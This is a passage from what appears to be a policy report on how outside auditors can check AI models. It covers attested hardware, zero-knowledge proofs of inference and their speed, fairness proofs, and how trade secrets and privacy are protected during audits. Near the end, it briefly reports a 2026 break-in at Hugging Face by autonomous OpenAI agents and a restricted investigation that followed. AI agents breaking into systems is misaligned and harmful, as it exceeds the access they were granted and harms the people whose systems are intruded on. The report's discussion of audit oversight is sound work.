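Two other remedies could let a company prove which model it ran without publishing the weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can sign a statement of what it ran. The company loads its model and the auditor loads the test, and neither has to show its material to the other. Customers can later check that they are using the audited model.

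Cai and colleagues consider this promising because it slows the model down much less than cryptographic proofs do. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that everyone has to trust the chip maker's keys and software, and that some AI chips don't support it.

Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a chip maker. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with an insurer that uses a private model to decide claims. The insurer publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one model but reveals nothing about that model. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the weights, that the committed model produced the answer.

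Such proofs were recently far too slow for language models. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds, or about 13 minutes, to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Costs have since fallen a lot:

- *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that published systems take between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per fragment of text. In the two that give a comparison, proving is roughly 10 to 1,000 times slower than running the model.
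- *Sable* (2026) describes a system 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM for a model of the same size, partly because of better hardware. It doesn't yet hide the weights.
- *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a proof for a model with 70 billion weights, though from a single run and only for a sample of the computation.
- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on the same model. Its proofs are much larger and disclose some of the weights.

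Proving a reply of 300 fragments would take between 6 seconds and 4.5 minutes, at 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per fragment. A mortgage applicant could wait that long, and a hospital could produce the proof after the patient has been seen. Proofs for large commercial models would probably take longer.

Some proofs also guarantee less than they seem to. Song's system checks a random sample of the computation. At its default setting, it could accept a response even if nearly half the computation was wrong, and lowering that limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times the resources per proof. The default is strict enough to catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for the whole response, but the guarantee doesn't cover small changes to the output, and a single word can determine a loan decision.

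A proof that the right model ran doesn't show that the model is fair. *FairZK* (2025) describes a way to prove fairness without revealing the model, but its largest example had only 47 million weights, and the proof took 343 seconds. A small language model with 7 billion weights is about 150 times larger. Luck and colleagues found that some cryptographic certificates of fairness hold only for the audit data, so auditors need fresh test cases that are independent of the model.

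For now, it would be more practical for the auditor to test the committed model's outputs in the ordinary way, and for the company to prove that the same model made the decisions in a random sample of customer cases. This would not cover anything that staff or other software did with the model's answers.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies resist giving internal access largely because a competitor with the weights could copy the product. Output access also carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used models' answers to train rival models and to extract training data. But companies already accept that risk when they sell access to customers, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse an output test.

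Casper and colleagues suggest three ways to protect a model's weights during an internal audit. Auditors could analyze the model on the company's servers without being able to copy it. They could work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do. They could also accept legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

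These safeguards make internal access feasible, but a company that hosts the auditors can also restrict what they find out. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation that followed a break-in by autonomous OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on what was the only outside investigation. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

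Privacy is a bigger obstacle to measuring group gaps than to inspecting weights. To measure a gap among real applicants, an auditor needs their files and group membership, which may include income, health and race. On-site work and secure hardware can limit who sees this information. Removing names would also help, but the auditor could then not test whether names affect decisions.

Cen and Alur note that EU data protection law requires access to personal data to be necessary and proportionate. The same standard would be a sensible guide to internal access. Auditors don't need the weights just to measure a gap, but they have a much stronger case for examining the model's internals if they have found a gap that nobody can explain or suspect that the provider falsified its answers.
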